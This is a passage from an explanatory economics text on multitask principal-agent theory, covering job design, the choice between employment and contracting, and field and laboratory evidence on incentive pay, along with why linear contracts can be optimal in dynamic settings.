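| Best commission α | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Time on the private activity | 0.51 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Effort for the principal | 2.38 | 2.80 | 1.60 | 2.33 |
| Total surplus | 2.47 | 2.40 | 2.08 | 2.17 |

The principal does best to allow the activity and pay a commission of 0.89 with the precise measure, and to ban it and pay 0.33 with the noisy one. She should introduce the ban once rσ² reaches about 0.97, where the best commission drops from 0.67 to 0.51. If she could observe effort, she would let the agent spend 0.4 units of time on the activity, so she bans it because measurement is poor, even though the activity has value.

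Holmström and Milgrom interpret bureaucratic rules as a replacement for incentives that would be too costly where performance is hard to measure. People who complain about red tape may still be right that each rule prevents something useful. Holmström makes the same argument about set office hours and bans on working for another firm. At home an employee can watch television or play with his children, so the model implies that people who work from home should have more performance-based pay.

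If a firm can restrict its employees more easily than it can restrict outside contractors, poor measurement gives it a second reason to hire an employee. It can forbid an employed salesperson to carry competitors' products, which would draw his attention away from the firm's own.

Under the rule for allowing activities, risk aversion, noise and the cost of effort affect the agent's freedom only through the commission. Researchers can therefore compare freedom with commissions across jobs without knowing which of these three caused the commissions to differ, if they assume that the private activities are similar in all the jobs.

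### Employment and contracting as two systems

In *The Firm as an Incentive System*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1994) proposed that strong performance pay, worker ownership of assets and freedom from direct control are complements, so using more of one raises the gain from using the others. They also expected the three to vary together across jobs.

In the example of the private activity, the gain from allowing it at a given commission is α − ½α² − 0.42. At a commission of 0.33, permission lowers the surplus by 0.14, but at 0.89 it raises the surplus by 0.07. The ownership example, with a variance of 0.25, has the same pattern in a stronger form:

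| Total surplus | No commission | Commission of 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| The principal owns the asset | 4.00 | 2.95 |
| The agent owns the asset | 2.92 | 4.18 |

A firm with salaried employees could gain by turning them into contractors who own the asset and earn a commission. But with either change alone, it would lose more than a quarter of the surplus. A manager who tried each change separately would probably conclude that both were mistakes.

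Holmström describes employment and contracting as two coherent systems, each with its own advantages. An independent sales representative owns the long-term value of his customer relationships, earns high commissions and may sell for other manufacturers. An employed salesperson has none of these benefits but is willing to divide his time as the firm asks. As a planner at Ahlstrom, Holmström had wanted to charge factories for investment funds at a price set partly by a market-like process. He came to think that attempts to bring the market inside the firm are generally misguided.

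The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) applies the idea to a researcher who enjoys basic science with no commercial use. His employer can forbid this research, or she can reward commercial work so strongly that he chooses to limit it. Self-employment is the extreme form of the second arrangement, because he has complete freedom but earns income only from commercially valuable results.

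The prediction that the instruments vary together is hard to test because an employer may give an especially able or trustworthy worker higher commissions and more freedom for separate reasons. The two would then be correlated even if neither made the other more useful. Data on jobs where an outside event changed how performance was measured would be better evidence, because the model predicts which way each instrument should then move.

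### Why two agents should not share a task

The principal can also change which tasks each job combines. In the contractor example with equal commissions, an error variance of 4 in the inspector's score kept both commissions down to 0.2. With a separate agent for each task, the commission on punctuality can rise to 1 while the commission on care stays at 0.2.

To study larger jobs, Holmstrom and Milgrom model two identical agents and a continuum of tasks, each tiny compared with a working day. The principal has decided how much effort each task needs and looks for the cheapest way to obtain it. She may divide the tasks between the agents as she likes or let both work on the same task, in which case the measure records their combined effort. The measurement errors are independent.

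A finite example gives nearly the same answers. It has 200 tasks, each needing 0.01 units of effort. Half are hard to measure, with an error variance of 0.01 each, and the other half are measured without error. Each agent's cost is ½E², where E is his total effort, and r = 1.

Suppose first that each agent does half of every task. Each then exerts a total effort of 1 at a marginal cost of 1, so the principal must pay each a commission of 1 on every task. The commission has to equal the agent's marginal cost however little of the task he does, because he could spend the time elsewhere. Each agent therefore bears the full risk of all 100 hard tasks, which requires a risk premium of 0.5. The two premiums add up to 1 and the effort costs add up to another 1, for a total of 2.

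The principal can instead give each agent 100 tasks, with no task shared. Total efforts, marginal costs and commissions stay the same, but only one agent bears the risk of each task. The premiums fall to 0.5 and the total cost to 1.5. The same rearrangement works for any set of shared tasks, which proves Proposition 5, that the agents should never share responsibility for a task. Putting a second person on a task adds a fixed cost because that person must also bear risk. Holmström suggests that this may be one reason for the common rule that each job should have one person in charge.

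### Who gets the hard-to-measure tasks

If one agent has a smaller workload than the other, his marginal cost is lower and so are his commissions. Suppose he has a task that is easy to measure and his busier colleague has one that is hard to measure but takes the same time. If they swap, their workloads stay the same, but the noisier measure now carries the lower commission, so the total risk premium falls. The principal can repeat such swaps until the agent with the lighter workload has the tasks that are hardest to measure (Proposition 6). When tasks differ in length, they should be compared by error variance per unit of effort, adjusted for how strongly the measure responds to effort.

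By Proposition 7, the workloads should also be unequal, although the agents are identical. With equal workloads the commissions are equal too, so it does not matter who does which task. If agent 1 has all 100 hard tasks and agent 2 all 100 easy ones, moving one hard task to agent 2 hardly changes the total effort cost, because both agents have the same marginal cost. Agent 1's commission falls from 1 to 0.99 on the 99 hard tasks he keeps. Agent 2's rises to 1.01, but he bears risk on only one task, so the total cost falls by about 0.01.

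Moving more tasks between the agents helps until the growing inequality in effort costs outweighs the reduction in risk. The best plan leaves agent 1 with 86 hard tasks and gives agent 2 the other 14 and all the easy ones.

| | Effort cost | Risk premium | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents share every task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| No shared tasks, equal workloads | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
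| Agent 1 has 86 hard tasks, agent 2 the rest | 1.02 | 0.41 | 1.43 |

Agent 2 works harder and earns commissions of 1.14, compared with 0.86 for agent 1. This is not unfair to either, because the fixed wages adjust so that each is as well off as in his best alternative. Most of the saving in this example comes from ending shared responsibility, and the unequal workloads add only about 5 per cent.

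The result is surprising because the solution of an economic model usually treats identical people identically. This is true of convex problems, in which the average of two equally good plans is at least as good as either. Here the two agents could swap roles at the same total cost of 1.43, but averaging the two plans would have each agent do half of every task, at a total cost of 2. The average costs more because an agent needs the full commission on a task to do even a small share of it, and his risk premium depends on the commission rather than the share. A search limited to equal treatment or small adjustments could therefore miss the best plan.

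### Where firms might divide work this way

Schools could have separate teachers for basic skills and for higher-order thinking, and Holmström adds that those who teach higher-order thinking should not be held accountable for narrow test results. A factory that pays piece rates could assign machine maintenance to someone other than the operator, so that the operator has less opportunity to neglect it.

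Holmstrom (1988), in *Agency Costs and Innovation*, applied similar reasoning to whole companies. Innovation is harder to measure than routine work, so managing both together either distorts attention or misallocates risk. He argued that large firms are therefore at a disadvantage in highly innovative research, partly because the bureaucracy that helps them control routine work hinders innovation. The argument covers only incentive costs, and a large firm may still have more money for research or more uses for its results.

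Moving people between jobs, like sharing a task, can make two people bear the risk of the same results. If the results of an agent's work appear only after his successor has taken over, the first agent's pay should depend on what happens during the successor's time. But seeing two people do the same job helps the principal judge how difficult it is.

### The authors' caveats

Holmstrom and Milgrom call their job-design model a first pass that caricatures how firms construct jobs. It assumes that tasks are small and that the principal can group them freely. But a worker paid for output can always hurry at the expense of quality, and the principal cannot assign the speed to one person and the care to another. Large tasks also leave less room for unequal workloads. If there are only two, of equal length, each agent takes one. When large tasks differ in length, the need to keep workloads similar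 could reverse some of the model's conclusions.

The assumption of independent errors matters too. If two tasks have the same error variance σ² and a correlation of 0.5, one agent with a commission of α on both has pay with a variance of 3α²σ². Two agents with one task each have a combined variance of 2α²σ². Separating such tasks also lets the principal compare the agents' results and filter out some of the luck they share. If the hard-to-measure tasks in a firm all depend on the same market, this is a reason against giving them to one person. Tasks whose errors tend to offset each other are better combined in one job.

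The best division of work also depends on whether tasks are complements, a case the model rules out. Suppose two tasks each need one unit of effort, and the cost function is the earlier quadratic one with K11 = K22 = 1. If the tasks are perfect substitutes (K12 = 1), the total effort cost is 1 whether two agents each specialize in one task or each do half of both. If the tasks are complements with K12 = −0.5, the total is still 1 with specialists but falls to 0.25 when the agents share both tasks. A school that assigned basic skills and higher-order thinking to different teachers would lose this saving if teaching each made it easier to teach the other.

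## What field data and experiments show

Researchers have mostly tested the direction of the model's predictions, because they rarely observe the quantities in the formulas. The one-task formula implies that commissions should be lower for noisier work. With several tasks, pay for a measured task should draw effort away from unmeasured substitutes. Firms should tend to use salaried employees instead of contractors on commission where performance is hard to measure.

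### Do riskier jobs have weaker incentives?

*The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) collected studies that compared the strength of incentives with some measure of risk. The table shows how many found a statistically significant relationship.

| | Negative, as the formula predicts | Not significant | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Sharecroppers | 0 | 0 | 3 |
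| Franchising | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The studies of executives mostly compare the fraction of the firm that an executive owns with the volatility of its share returns. The studies of sharecroppers compare the farmer's share of the crop with the variability of yields or profits. Franchising an outlet gives its operator strong incentives, so the franchising studies test whether chains are more likely to do it where business is riskier. Seven other studies, on subjects from sales staff to Japanese subcontractors, show no consistent pattern.

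Counting significant results is crude, because a small study can easily miss a real relationship. But a strong and common predicted effect should appear more often than this, especially since journals may be more willing to publish results that agree with the theory.

All of these studies test only the sign of the relationship. The formula implies something more exact. If a unit of effort is worth 1, then

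1/α = 1 + rcσ²

so among similar agents 1/α should rise in a straight line with the variance of the measure. To check this, a researcher would need the noise in the agent's own performance measure, and the volatility of a company's shares is a poor substitute for it.

### When the agent knows more than the principal

Prendergast explains the missing trade-off by arguing that uncertainty also affects how much employers delegate. In his example, a construction company has projects in Canada and Armenia. In Canada, headquarters knows how to do business, so it makes most of the decisions, watches what the manager does and pays a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia, it doesn't know what the manager should do, so it leaves the decisions to him and ties his pay to the project's profit.

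A small model shows how this can reverse the usual prediction. The agent is risk neutral and can work on either of two activities. Their returns are independent and normal with mean zero and variance σ², and only the agent knows them. One activity also gives the agent a small private benefit b, but the principal does not know which one.

If the principal monitors effort and pays for it, the agent picks the activity he enjoys, and its expected return is zero. If she pays him a commission of 1 on output, he picks the more profitable activity. The expected value of the larger of the two returns is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. Suppose that measuring output costs m more than monitoring effort. Paying for output is then better when

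σ/√π > m + b/2

With m = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the principal switches to output pay once σ exceeds about 0.44. More uncertainty therefore raises the commission on output from 0 to 1.

In Prendergast's model, σ² is the variance of returns that the agent knows in advance and can act on, whereas in the Holmström–Milgrom formula it is the variance of the error ε in the performance measure, which neither side can predict. Data on volatility mix the two kinds of uncertainty, so both theories could be right, with luck lowering commissions and the agent's private knowledge raising them.

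An older study of farming in Andhra Pradesh, India, supports the argument about delegation. Tobacco yields there were much less certain than rice yields, yet tobacco farmers were more likely to rent land for a fixed sum. A fixed rent amounts to a commission of 1, because the farmer keeps all extra income from the crop. Land that suits rice usually suits little else, so rice farmers had few decisions to make when prices changed. Strong incentives were more useful for tobacco farmers because they had more decisions to make.

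Prendergast also cites Francine Lafontaine's 1992 study of franchising. Chains in riskier sectors were more likely to franchise, but risk had no significant relationship with the royalty rate franchisees paid. Prendergast takes this as support for his argument, since all franchisees have considerable freedom to decide. The support is weak, because imprecise data could also explain the lack of a significant relationship.

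The delegation argument requires a reliable measure of output. A surgeon whose pay depends on his patients' mortality can avoid difficult cases, and colleagues are less likely to notice this in experimental surgery than in appendix removals. If uncertainty makes such manipulation much easier, Prendergast's model also predicts weaker incentives in uncertain settings. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to reject, because researchers can use it to explain either a positive or a negative relationship between uncertainty and incentives unless they also measure discretion and manipulation.

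### How matching hides the trade-off

People do not end up in jobs at random, and this can reverse the observed relationship between risk and incentives even if the formula is right. Suppose a safe crop has σ² = 1 and a risky one has σ² = 4, with c = 1. A cautious farmer has r = 1 and a bolder one has r = 0.1. The formula gives the following shares of the crop.

| | Safe crop | Risky crop |
|---|---|---|
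| Cautious farmer, r = 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Bold farmer, r = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Either farmer would get a smaller share for growing the risky crop than for growing the safe one. But if the cautious farmer grows the safe crop and the bold one grows the risky crop, the data contain only a share of 0.50 for the safe crop and 0.71 for the risky one. A researcher who cannot see the farmers' attitudes to risk would conclude that risk strengthens incentives. In the model, farmers and landlords have a reason to match this way, because the total surplus is 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the opposite match.

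Daniel Ackerberg and Maristella Botticini addressed this problem in a 2002 study of sharecropping, using a farmer's wealth as a sign of how well he could bear risk. According to Prendergast, once they allowed for matching, they found that wealthier farmers were more likely to rent, as the theory of risk sharing predicts. This result supports the trade-off between risk and incentives, but not exponential utility, under which wealth does not affect attitudes to risk. It fits the formula only if wealthier farmers happen to have a lower r.

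Experimenters can avoid the matching problem by setting the noise themselves. Corgnet and Hernán-González, in *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, created a workplace in the laboratory and varied how closely output followed effort. When the relationship was noisier, principals raised fixed pay and lowered performance pay, as the model predicts. But agents produced substantially more in the noisy setting despite their weaker incentives, whereas in the model effort is α/c, so a lower commission α should have reduced it.

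### Speed and defects in Chinese factories

To test whether a reward draws effort away from unmeasured work, a researcher has to observe work that the employer cannot. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) studied 126 workers who did simple jobs, such as packing clocks and alarm devices, in five factories in Fujian, China. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected no more than 5 per cent of the units and did not record who had made the faulty ones. The researchers hired inspectors to check every unit secretly and trace it to its maker.

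The experiment began with a period of normal pay. Each worker then spent about a day with a bonus and about a day with only a letter of encouragement. Half the workers, chosen at random, had the bonus first. The bonus paid a fixed amount for each unit above an hourly target, which averaged 24 per cent more than normal output. Bonuses were roughly 40 per cent of base pay.

Compared with normal pay, hourly output rose by about 9 per cent with the letter and 25 per cent with the bonus. Workers made 0.9 per cent of all possible defects under normal pay, 1.2 per cent with the letter and 1.6 per cent with the bonus. The difference between the last two figures is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). After adjusting for differences between workers, Hong and colleagues estimate that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72 per cent relative to the letter, a clearly significant difference.

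Defects were rare to begin with, so the 72 per cent increase was small in absolute terms, and output net of defects still rose. Holmström advises firms that it is typically best to avoid strong financial incentives, and cites Wells Fargo as a warning, but a factory owner who saw these figures might well keep the bonus. The decision would depend on how much a defect costs once it reaches a customer, which the experiment did not measure.

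Workers on a flat hourly wage accounted for nearly all of the effect. The bonus raised their output by 29 per cent relative to the letter, and their defect rate rose by 97 per cent. Workers who already earned piece rates increased output by only 3.7 per cent, and their defect rate did not change significantly. In the journal version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) again report a significant loss of quality only among flat-rate workers.

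The closed-form solution does not predict this difference. With a quadratic cost function, K is constant, so an extra commission adds the same amount of effort whether the agent starts with a flat wage or a piece rate. Hong and colleagues explain the weaker response of piece-rate workers by assuming that marginal cost rises faster and faster with effort. Their results support the idea that workers shift effort toward rewarded tasks, but count against a constant K.

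The comparison is not conclusive, since the two groups worked in different factories and on different tasks. Hong and colleagues doubt that workers had sorted themselves by type of pay, because the jobs needed little training and each factory had chosen its pay system to suit its main products, not these supporting tasks.

### Why many studies find no loss of quality

Most earlier studies found little or no loss of quality under performance pay. Hong and colleagues point out that in many of these studies the employer could observe quality, even if the contract did not reward it. In one study, for example, windscreen installers earned piece rates but had to replace any faulty windscreen at their own cost. In an earlier experiment at one of the Fujian factories, managers could see the quality of the work, and a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality.

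An experiment at an economics journal shows that the effects of incentive pay can depend on whether the people who receive the work know who did it. The journal paid its referees, the academics who assess submitted papers, to send their reports on time. The referees became faster, and their advice to the editor, who knew their names, got no worse. But their reports to the authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter.

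Not all studies find that workers neglect unrewarded quality. Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015) tried to reconcile the mixed evidence in *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*. According to Hong and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that people on a piece rate produced better quality than people on a flat wage. This could happen if workers took the piece rate as a sign that the employer was checking their work closely. The 1991 model excludes this effect because it assumes the agent knows exactly what the principal can measure.

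### A choice between piece rates and trust

Fehr and Schmidt (2004), in *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, tested the multitask problem without noise or risk. Students in Munich played principals and agents in anonymous pairs, with a new partner in each of ten rounds. The agent chose efforts e1 and e2, each between 1 and 10, on two tasks. His cost depended only on the total, and the principal earned 10e1e2, so she wanted effort on both. She could see both efforts but base a contract only on the first.

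The principal offered either a piece rate on task 1 or a fixed wage with the promise of a bonus, which she was free not to pay. If everyone cared only about money, no principal would pay a bonus, so no agent would work for one. The best contract would then be a piece rate of 5, which would earn the principal a profit of 40 tokens (the experiment's currency), compared with nothing from the bonus contract.

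Principals nevertheless chose the bonus contract in 267 of 330 offers, and they were right to do so.

| | Piece rate | Voluntary bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Share of offers | 19% | 81% |
| Average total effort | 11.70 | 12.05 |
| Principal's average profit, in tokens | 67 | 237 |

Under the piece rate, agents put an average of 8.95 units of effort into task 1 and 2.75 into task 2, while under the bonus contract they divided their effort almost equally. Total effort hardly differed between the contracts, so nearly all of the gain came from how agents divided it. Agents also earned more under the bonus contract.

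Trust was not always rewarded. A quarter of the agents with a bonus contract chose the minimum effort on both tasks. In 45 of the 175 cases in which total effort was at least 10, the principal paid no bonus. But agents who supplied the maximum of 20 units received over 250 tokens on average, well above their effort cost of 150.

The agents responded to piece rates as the multitask model predicts, but the principals did not choose contracts as it predicts. Fehr and Schmidt explain the bonuses by assuming that some people dislike unequal payoffs and will give up money to reduce them. If this explanation is right, a fixed salary in a real firm may work partly because employees expect the employer to reward good work later. The model would then be right that the employer should not pay a commission on the measured task, but it would omit part of the reason employees work without one.

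### Two trials of teachers' pay

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied a programme in western Kenya in which a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools, chosen at random from a group of 100. The prizes, such as a suit or a tea set, were worth between 21 and 43 per cent of a month's salary. They went to all teachers of the upper grades at the schools with the best or most improved results in district exams. The charity assigned a very low score to pupils who missed the exam, so that schools would not gain from leaving weak pupils out.

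Scores on the prize formula rose substantially, but two-thirds of the increase came from more pupils sitting the exam. Pupils also did better on the district exams. On tests that did not count towards the prizes, any gains were small and statistically insignificant. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions but were still absent about a fifth of the time. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework, but their pupils reported no difference from other schools. The gains on the prize formula did not last after the programme ended.

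The Kenyan teachers responded to the prizes much as opponents of test-based pay expected, but the trial gives little evidence that rewarded work displaced other work. Attendance and homework did not fall, and the teachers seem to have added exam preparation to what they already did. The exam was a distorted measure of learning, but that does not show that the tasks were substitutes in the teachers' cost of effort.

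A larger trial in Andhra Pradesh had more encouraging results. It covered 500 schools and about 55,000 pupils, according to a 2009 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Teacher Performance Pay*. Some schools paid bonuses to individual teachers and others to the whole staff. Other groups of schools received an extra teacher, a cash grant or nothing. The bonuses depended on the average improvement in pupils' test scores and averaged only 3 per cent of annual pay. An early version of the study, *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*, reports gains of 0.19 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.12 in language.

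Muralidharan and Sundararaman's *Teacher Performance Pay* (2009) found that pupils at schools that offered bonuses also did better in subjects that earned their teachers no bonus. Individual and group bonuses worked equally well in the first year, but individual bonuses did better in the second. PDEL's *Teacher Performance Pay*, a summary from a University of California research centre, reports no sign that teachers gamed the scheme. Bonuses were three times as cost-effective as giving schools an extra teacher or a grant.

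The gains in unrewarded subjects could mean that subjects are complements in the teacher's cost. They could also arise because a pupil who learns to read better will understand a science textbook better, even if the science teacher changes nothing. Test scores alone cannot show which explanation is right, and they are a poor measure of curiosity and spoken expression.

The two trials differed in too many ways to show whether teaching tasks are usually substitutes or complements. In Kenya, about half of the schools won prizes for results on a mostly multiple-choice exam that teachers could coach for. In India, bonuses rewarded improvement on independently administered tests. A school system copying either scheme should probably choose the test as carefully as the size of the bonus.

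### Sales forces and franchised restaurants

The third prediction concerns who does the work as well as how they are paid. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on the electronics industry by Erin Anderson, some of it with David Schmittlein. As the ownership model predicts, firms tended to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent representatives, when some aspects of a salesperson's performance were hard to measure. The model also predicts that greater risk makes employment more likely, but Prendergast lists the Anderson and Schmittlein study among those that found no significant link between risk and this choice.

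The finding on measurement does not show which of the 1991 paper's two explanations is right. Firms may employ salespeople to protect customer relations that nobody can measure, or to keep them from selling competitors' products.

Fast-food chains offer a closer comparison because they often franchise some restaurants and run otherwise identical ones themselves. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that franchisees face steep incentives while the managers of company-owned restaurants receive no incentive pay. Prendergast describes the managers' incentives as weaker, not absent. Either way, the difference fits the jump in incentives that the ownership model predicts. Prendergast's delegation model also predicts a jump, so the difference does not favour either theory.

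The prediction that poor measurement favours employment applies only when the results are hard to measure, so studies of where chains franchise do not contradict it. All eight that Prendergast lists found that franchising is more common where direct monitoring is costly, for instance far from headquarters or in thinly populated areas. Distance makes it harder to watch the manager, but not to count the restaurant's sales. A chain that cannot supervise a distant manager loses much of the benefit of employing him, while a franchisee's earnings still give him a reason to work.

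Surveys of many occupations are consistent with the model. Fehr and Schmidt cite a large study by Charles Brown, who found that incentive pay is less likely in jobs with a variety of duties. They also cite a study that found that workers on piece rates or commissions tend to have more autonomy and fewer tasks than those on hourly pay or salaries. However, Prendergast's argument implies the link with autonomy just as the model does.

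### Why r, K and Σ are hard to estimate

A full test of the formula α = (I + rKΣ)⁻¹p would require separate estimates of r, K, Σ and p. With two tasks, there are nine unknowns (three distinct entries each in K and Σ, two in p, and r), but a contract provides only two commissions. More contracts of the same kind would not separate r from Σ, because the formula contains only their product.

Experiments that change pay can help estimate K. The agent's efforts respond to commissions through K⁻¹, so the change in each effort per unit change in one commission gives one column of K⁻¹. To estimate all of K⁻¹, the researcher has to vary both commissions and observe both efforts, including any that the employer cannot see. Hong and colleagues did part of this by varying the reward for quantity and secretly measuring quality. However, they did not vary a reward for quality, and a defect rate does not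 show how many units of effort went into avoiding defects.

If the agent's effort stays constant under an unchanged contract, the variance of his results is σ², which makes the noise easier to estimate. But if he works harder whenever he sees a good opportunity, as the manager in Armenia would, his results also vary with his effort. A researcher who treats all the variation as luck will then overestimate the noise.

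In the one-task case, a researcher who knows c, σ² and the marginal value of effort to the principal can calculate r from the commission. The marginal value is needed because a commission of 0.5 fits both a marginal value of 1 with rcσ² = 1 and a marginal value of 0.5 with a risk-neutral agent. An r calculated this way cannot be used to test the formula, because the calculation assumes that the formula is correct. To test it, the researcher would need to measure the agent's risk aversion in some other way, such as by offering him a choice between gambles, and then check whether it predicts his commission.

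## Why a linear contract can be optimal

The formula α* = 1/(1 + rcσ²) gives the best linear contract, but it does not show that the principal should offer a linear contract. If the agent chooses his effort only once, before he sees any results, she can do much better. *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999, completed in 1975) gives conditions under which a contract based on output alone comes as close as she likes to the first best. When the noise is normal, she can do this by paying a fixed wage unless output is extremely low, in which case she punishes the agent severely.

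### Rare, severe punishments

Suppose the agent's effort is either 0 or 1 and σ = 1. The likelihood ratio at an output x is the probability density of x without effort divided by its density with effort. For the normal distribution it is

f0(x)/f1(x) = exp(½ − x)

An output of 0.5 is equally likely whether or not the agent worked. An output of −3 is 33 times as likely if he did not work, and an output of −6 is 665 times as likely. Outputs this low are very rare, but they are strong evidence that the agent did not work. Holmström compares this with noise that has a lower limit, where output below a certain level would prove that the agent had not worked. The principal could then punish such output without ever punishing an agent who had worked. Normal noise has no lower limit, but the principal can do almost as well by punishing outputs far down in its lower tail.

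Let r = 1 and let effort cost the agent 0.5. The principal pays a fixed wage and deducts a fine D if output falls below a cut-off. Write P1 for the probability of the fine if he works and P0 for the probability if he does not. The smallest fine that makes him willing to work satisfies

exp(0.5)[1 + P1(exp(D) − 1)] = 1 + P0(exp(D) − 1)

and his risk premium is ln[1 + P1(exp(D) − 1)] − P1D.

| Cut-off | Chance of a fine if he works | Chance of a fine if he does not | Fine | Risk premium |
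|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 1.85 | 0.073 |
| −3 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 740 | 6.2 | 0.016 |
| −6 | 1 in 780 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 20.3 | 0.0008 |

A linear contract would need a commission of at least 0.5 to make the agent work, with a risk premium of 0.125. The fines cost less because they fall almost entirely on an agent who does not work. As the cut-off moves down, the fine grows, but the chance that an agent who works will pay it shrinks much faster.

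If the agent can choose any effort level, the fine must be larger to deter him from working slightly less than he should. With the usual effort cost e²/2 and a cut-off of −6, a fine of about 25.6 makes him choose the first-best effort of 1. The total surplus is 0.35, compared with 0.25 under the best linear contract and 0.50 in the first best. Getting within 0.01 of the first-best surplus requires a cut-off of about −99 and a fine of about 5,000, or $50 million if one unit of money is $10,000. The contract works only if the agent's utility has no lower limit and he could suffer such a loss.

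For the same reason, no contract is optimal. In the usual one-shot model, an optimal contract would have to set the reciprocal of the agent's marginal utility of pay equal to a constant plus a positive multiple of 1 − f0(x)/f1(x). The reciprocal is always positive, but that sum becomes negative when output is low enough. The principal can always gain a little more by lowering the cut-off and raising the fine.

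Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic, but he did not want to assume linear pay merely because it is simple and common. In one-shot models, the best contract depends on the likelihood ratio, so these models could explain the widespread use of piece rates only if very different jobs had similar ratios. He attributes the problem to the agent choosing a single number while the principal can set a separate payment for every possible output. He and Milgrom gave the agent more choices in their 1987 paper.

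### An agent who sees his results as he works

A salesperson works for m periods and receives all his pay at the end. In each period he makes at most one sale. Knowing his earlier results, he chooses the probability q of a sale, at a monetary cost of c(q). The principal sees when each sale took place and can make the final payment depend on the whole history in any way she likes. Even so, Holmström and Milgrom proved that she can do no better than offer the same base pay and the same bonus for a sale in every period.

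The proof can start from the last period. After any history, the contract specifies one final payment if the agent makes a last sale and another if he does not. By then, his earlier effort costs are a fixed sum of money. With exponential utility, a fixed sum does not change how he ranks risky prospects, so he responds to the gap between the two payments the same way after a good year as after a bad one. The best gap for the principal is therefore also the same after every history.

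Let V be the certainty equivalent, net of the last period's effort cost, that the contract gives the agent after a particular history. The principal can deliver V most profitably by promising V as a sure sum and adding the best one-period contract. If the original contract's last period differs from this, she can replace it without changing V.

In the period before, the agent cares about the future only through V. The principal's profit from the last period, apart from V, is the same whatever has happened so far. V therefore takes the place of the final payment in a problem that is one period shorter, and the same argument applies again. Working back to the first period, she finds that the agent should receive s0 for each period without a sale and s1 for each period with one. If he makes N sales, his total pay is

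w = ms0 + (s1 − s0)N

For example, let a sale be worth 1, c(q) = q² and r = 1, with a reservation payoff of zero. The best one-period contract pays about 0.63 for a sale and −0.07 for no sale, and the agent sells with probability of about 0.30. Over 12 periods, his total pay is −0.89 + 0.70N, where N is the number of sales, so the timing of the sales doesn't affect his pay.

Both assumptions about the agent matter here. If wealth made him more tolerant of risk, the best bonus in December would depend on how much he had sold by November. If effort were a separate loss of utility instead of a monetary cost, an agent who already expected high pay would need a larger bonus to make the same effort.

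The contract can ignore the timing of sales, although this may seem wasteful given Holmström's earlier result that a contract should use any signal with additional information about the agent's action. He explains that the principal wants the same effort in every period, and the order of the sales does not help her obtain it.

### The continuous-time version

The argument also works when the periods become very short. Suppose output rises or falls by σ/√m in each of m periods, and effort e makes the probability of a rise

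½ + e/(2σ√m)

Output then grows by e/m per period on average, or by e in total, and the variance of the total is close to σ². As m increases, the path of output approaches a Brownian motion with drift. A Brownian motion is a continuous random path whose changes over separate intervals are independent and normally distributed, with variance proportional to the length of the interval. The drift, the average rate at which the path rises, equals the agent's effort. If he keeps his effort constant from time 0 to time 1, final output is X = e + ε, as in the one-task model.

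With 10,000 periods and σ = 1, an effort of 1 raises the probability of a rise from 0.500 to 0.505. A single fall is only 1.01 times as likely without effort as with it, so no single period provides the kind of evidence that the severe punishments rely on.

Now suppose the principal wants effort et at time t, which may depend on what has happened so far. The agent will supply it only if his pay changes by αt = cet for each unit by which output unexpectedly changes at that moment. The principal must also cover his effort cost and his risk premium. With a reservation payoff of zero, his final pay is

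w = ∫(cet²/2 + rαt²σ²/2)dt + ∫αt(dXt − etdt)

The first integral repays the cost and the premium, and the second is his commission on unexpected changes in output. Since the second integral is zero on average, the principal's expected profit per unit of time is

et − cet²/2 − rc²et²σ²/2

This expression is the same at every moment and after every history, so the same effort is always best. With constant effort, αt is a constant α, the second integral is α(X − e), and pay is a fixed wage plus αX. Maximising the expression gives α = 1/(1 + rcσ²), as in the one-task model.

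When r = c = σ² = 1, no contract of any shape yields more than 0.25 in the dynamic model. In the one-shot model, the parties could get close to 0.50 with the same normal noise. The difference arises because the agent in the dynamic model can adjust his effort as the results come in. According to a note in Holmström's lecture, this lets him give final output almost any distribution he likes, instead of only shifting the mean of a normal one.

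The solution to the continuous-time model resembles that of the simple one-task model closely enough that economists can use the simple model and cite the continuous-time one to justify it. *Compensation Plans for Single- and Multi-Product Salesforces*, for instance, applies the continuous-time model to salespeople who adjust their effort based on their sales so far, and finds that most earlier predictions about sales pay still hold.

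### What a quota does to effort

A fine below a cut-off and a bonus above a quota have the same shape, and both lead the agent to work at the wrong times. When r = c = σ² = 1, his behaviour has a simple solution. The benefit of being able to choose his later effort exactly offsets the cost of risk, so his certainty equivalent at any moment equals the average pay he would receive if he stopped working. His effort is the rate at which this average rises with output. Suppose he earns a bonus b if final output reaches a quota, and let d be his distance from the quota and τ the share of the period that is left. Then

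e = (b/√τ)φ(d/√τ)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The table shows his effort for a bonus of 1.

| Output so far | Half the period left | One tenth left |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly at the quota | 0.56 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 above or below it | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 1 above or below it | 0.21 | 0.01 |

A commission of 0.5 would lead the agent to exert an effort of 0.5 in every cell. Under the quota, he works very hard near the end if the result is in doubt and hardly at all if the quota is already safely met or out of reach. This is wasteful because the marginal cost of effort rises with effort. Working at a rate of 1 for half the period costs 0.25, whereas working at 0.5 throughout produces the same output at a cost of 0.125.

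The severe punishments fail by a wider margin. A cut-off of −6 and a fine of 25.6 brought first-best effort in the one-shot model, but under the same terms an agent who sees his output starts with an effort of about 0.00000016. He can wait because he will have time to work if output drifts towards −6, which almost never happens.

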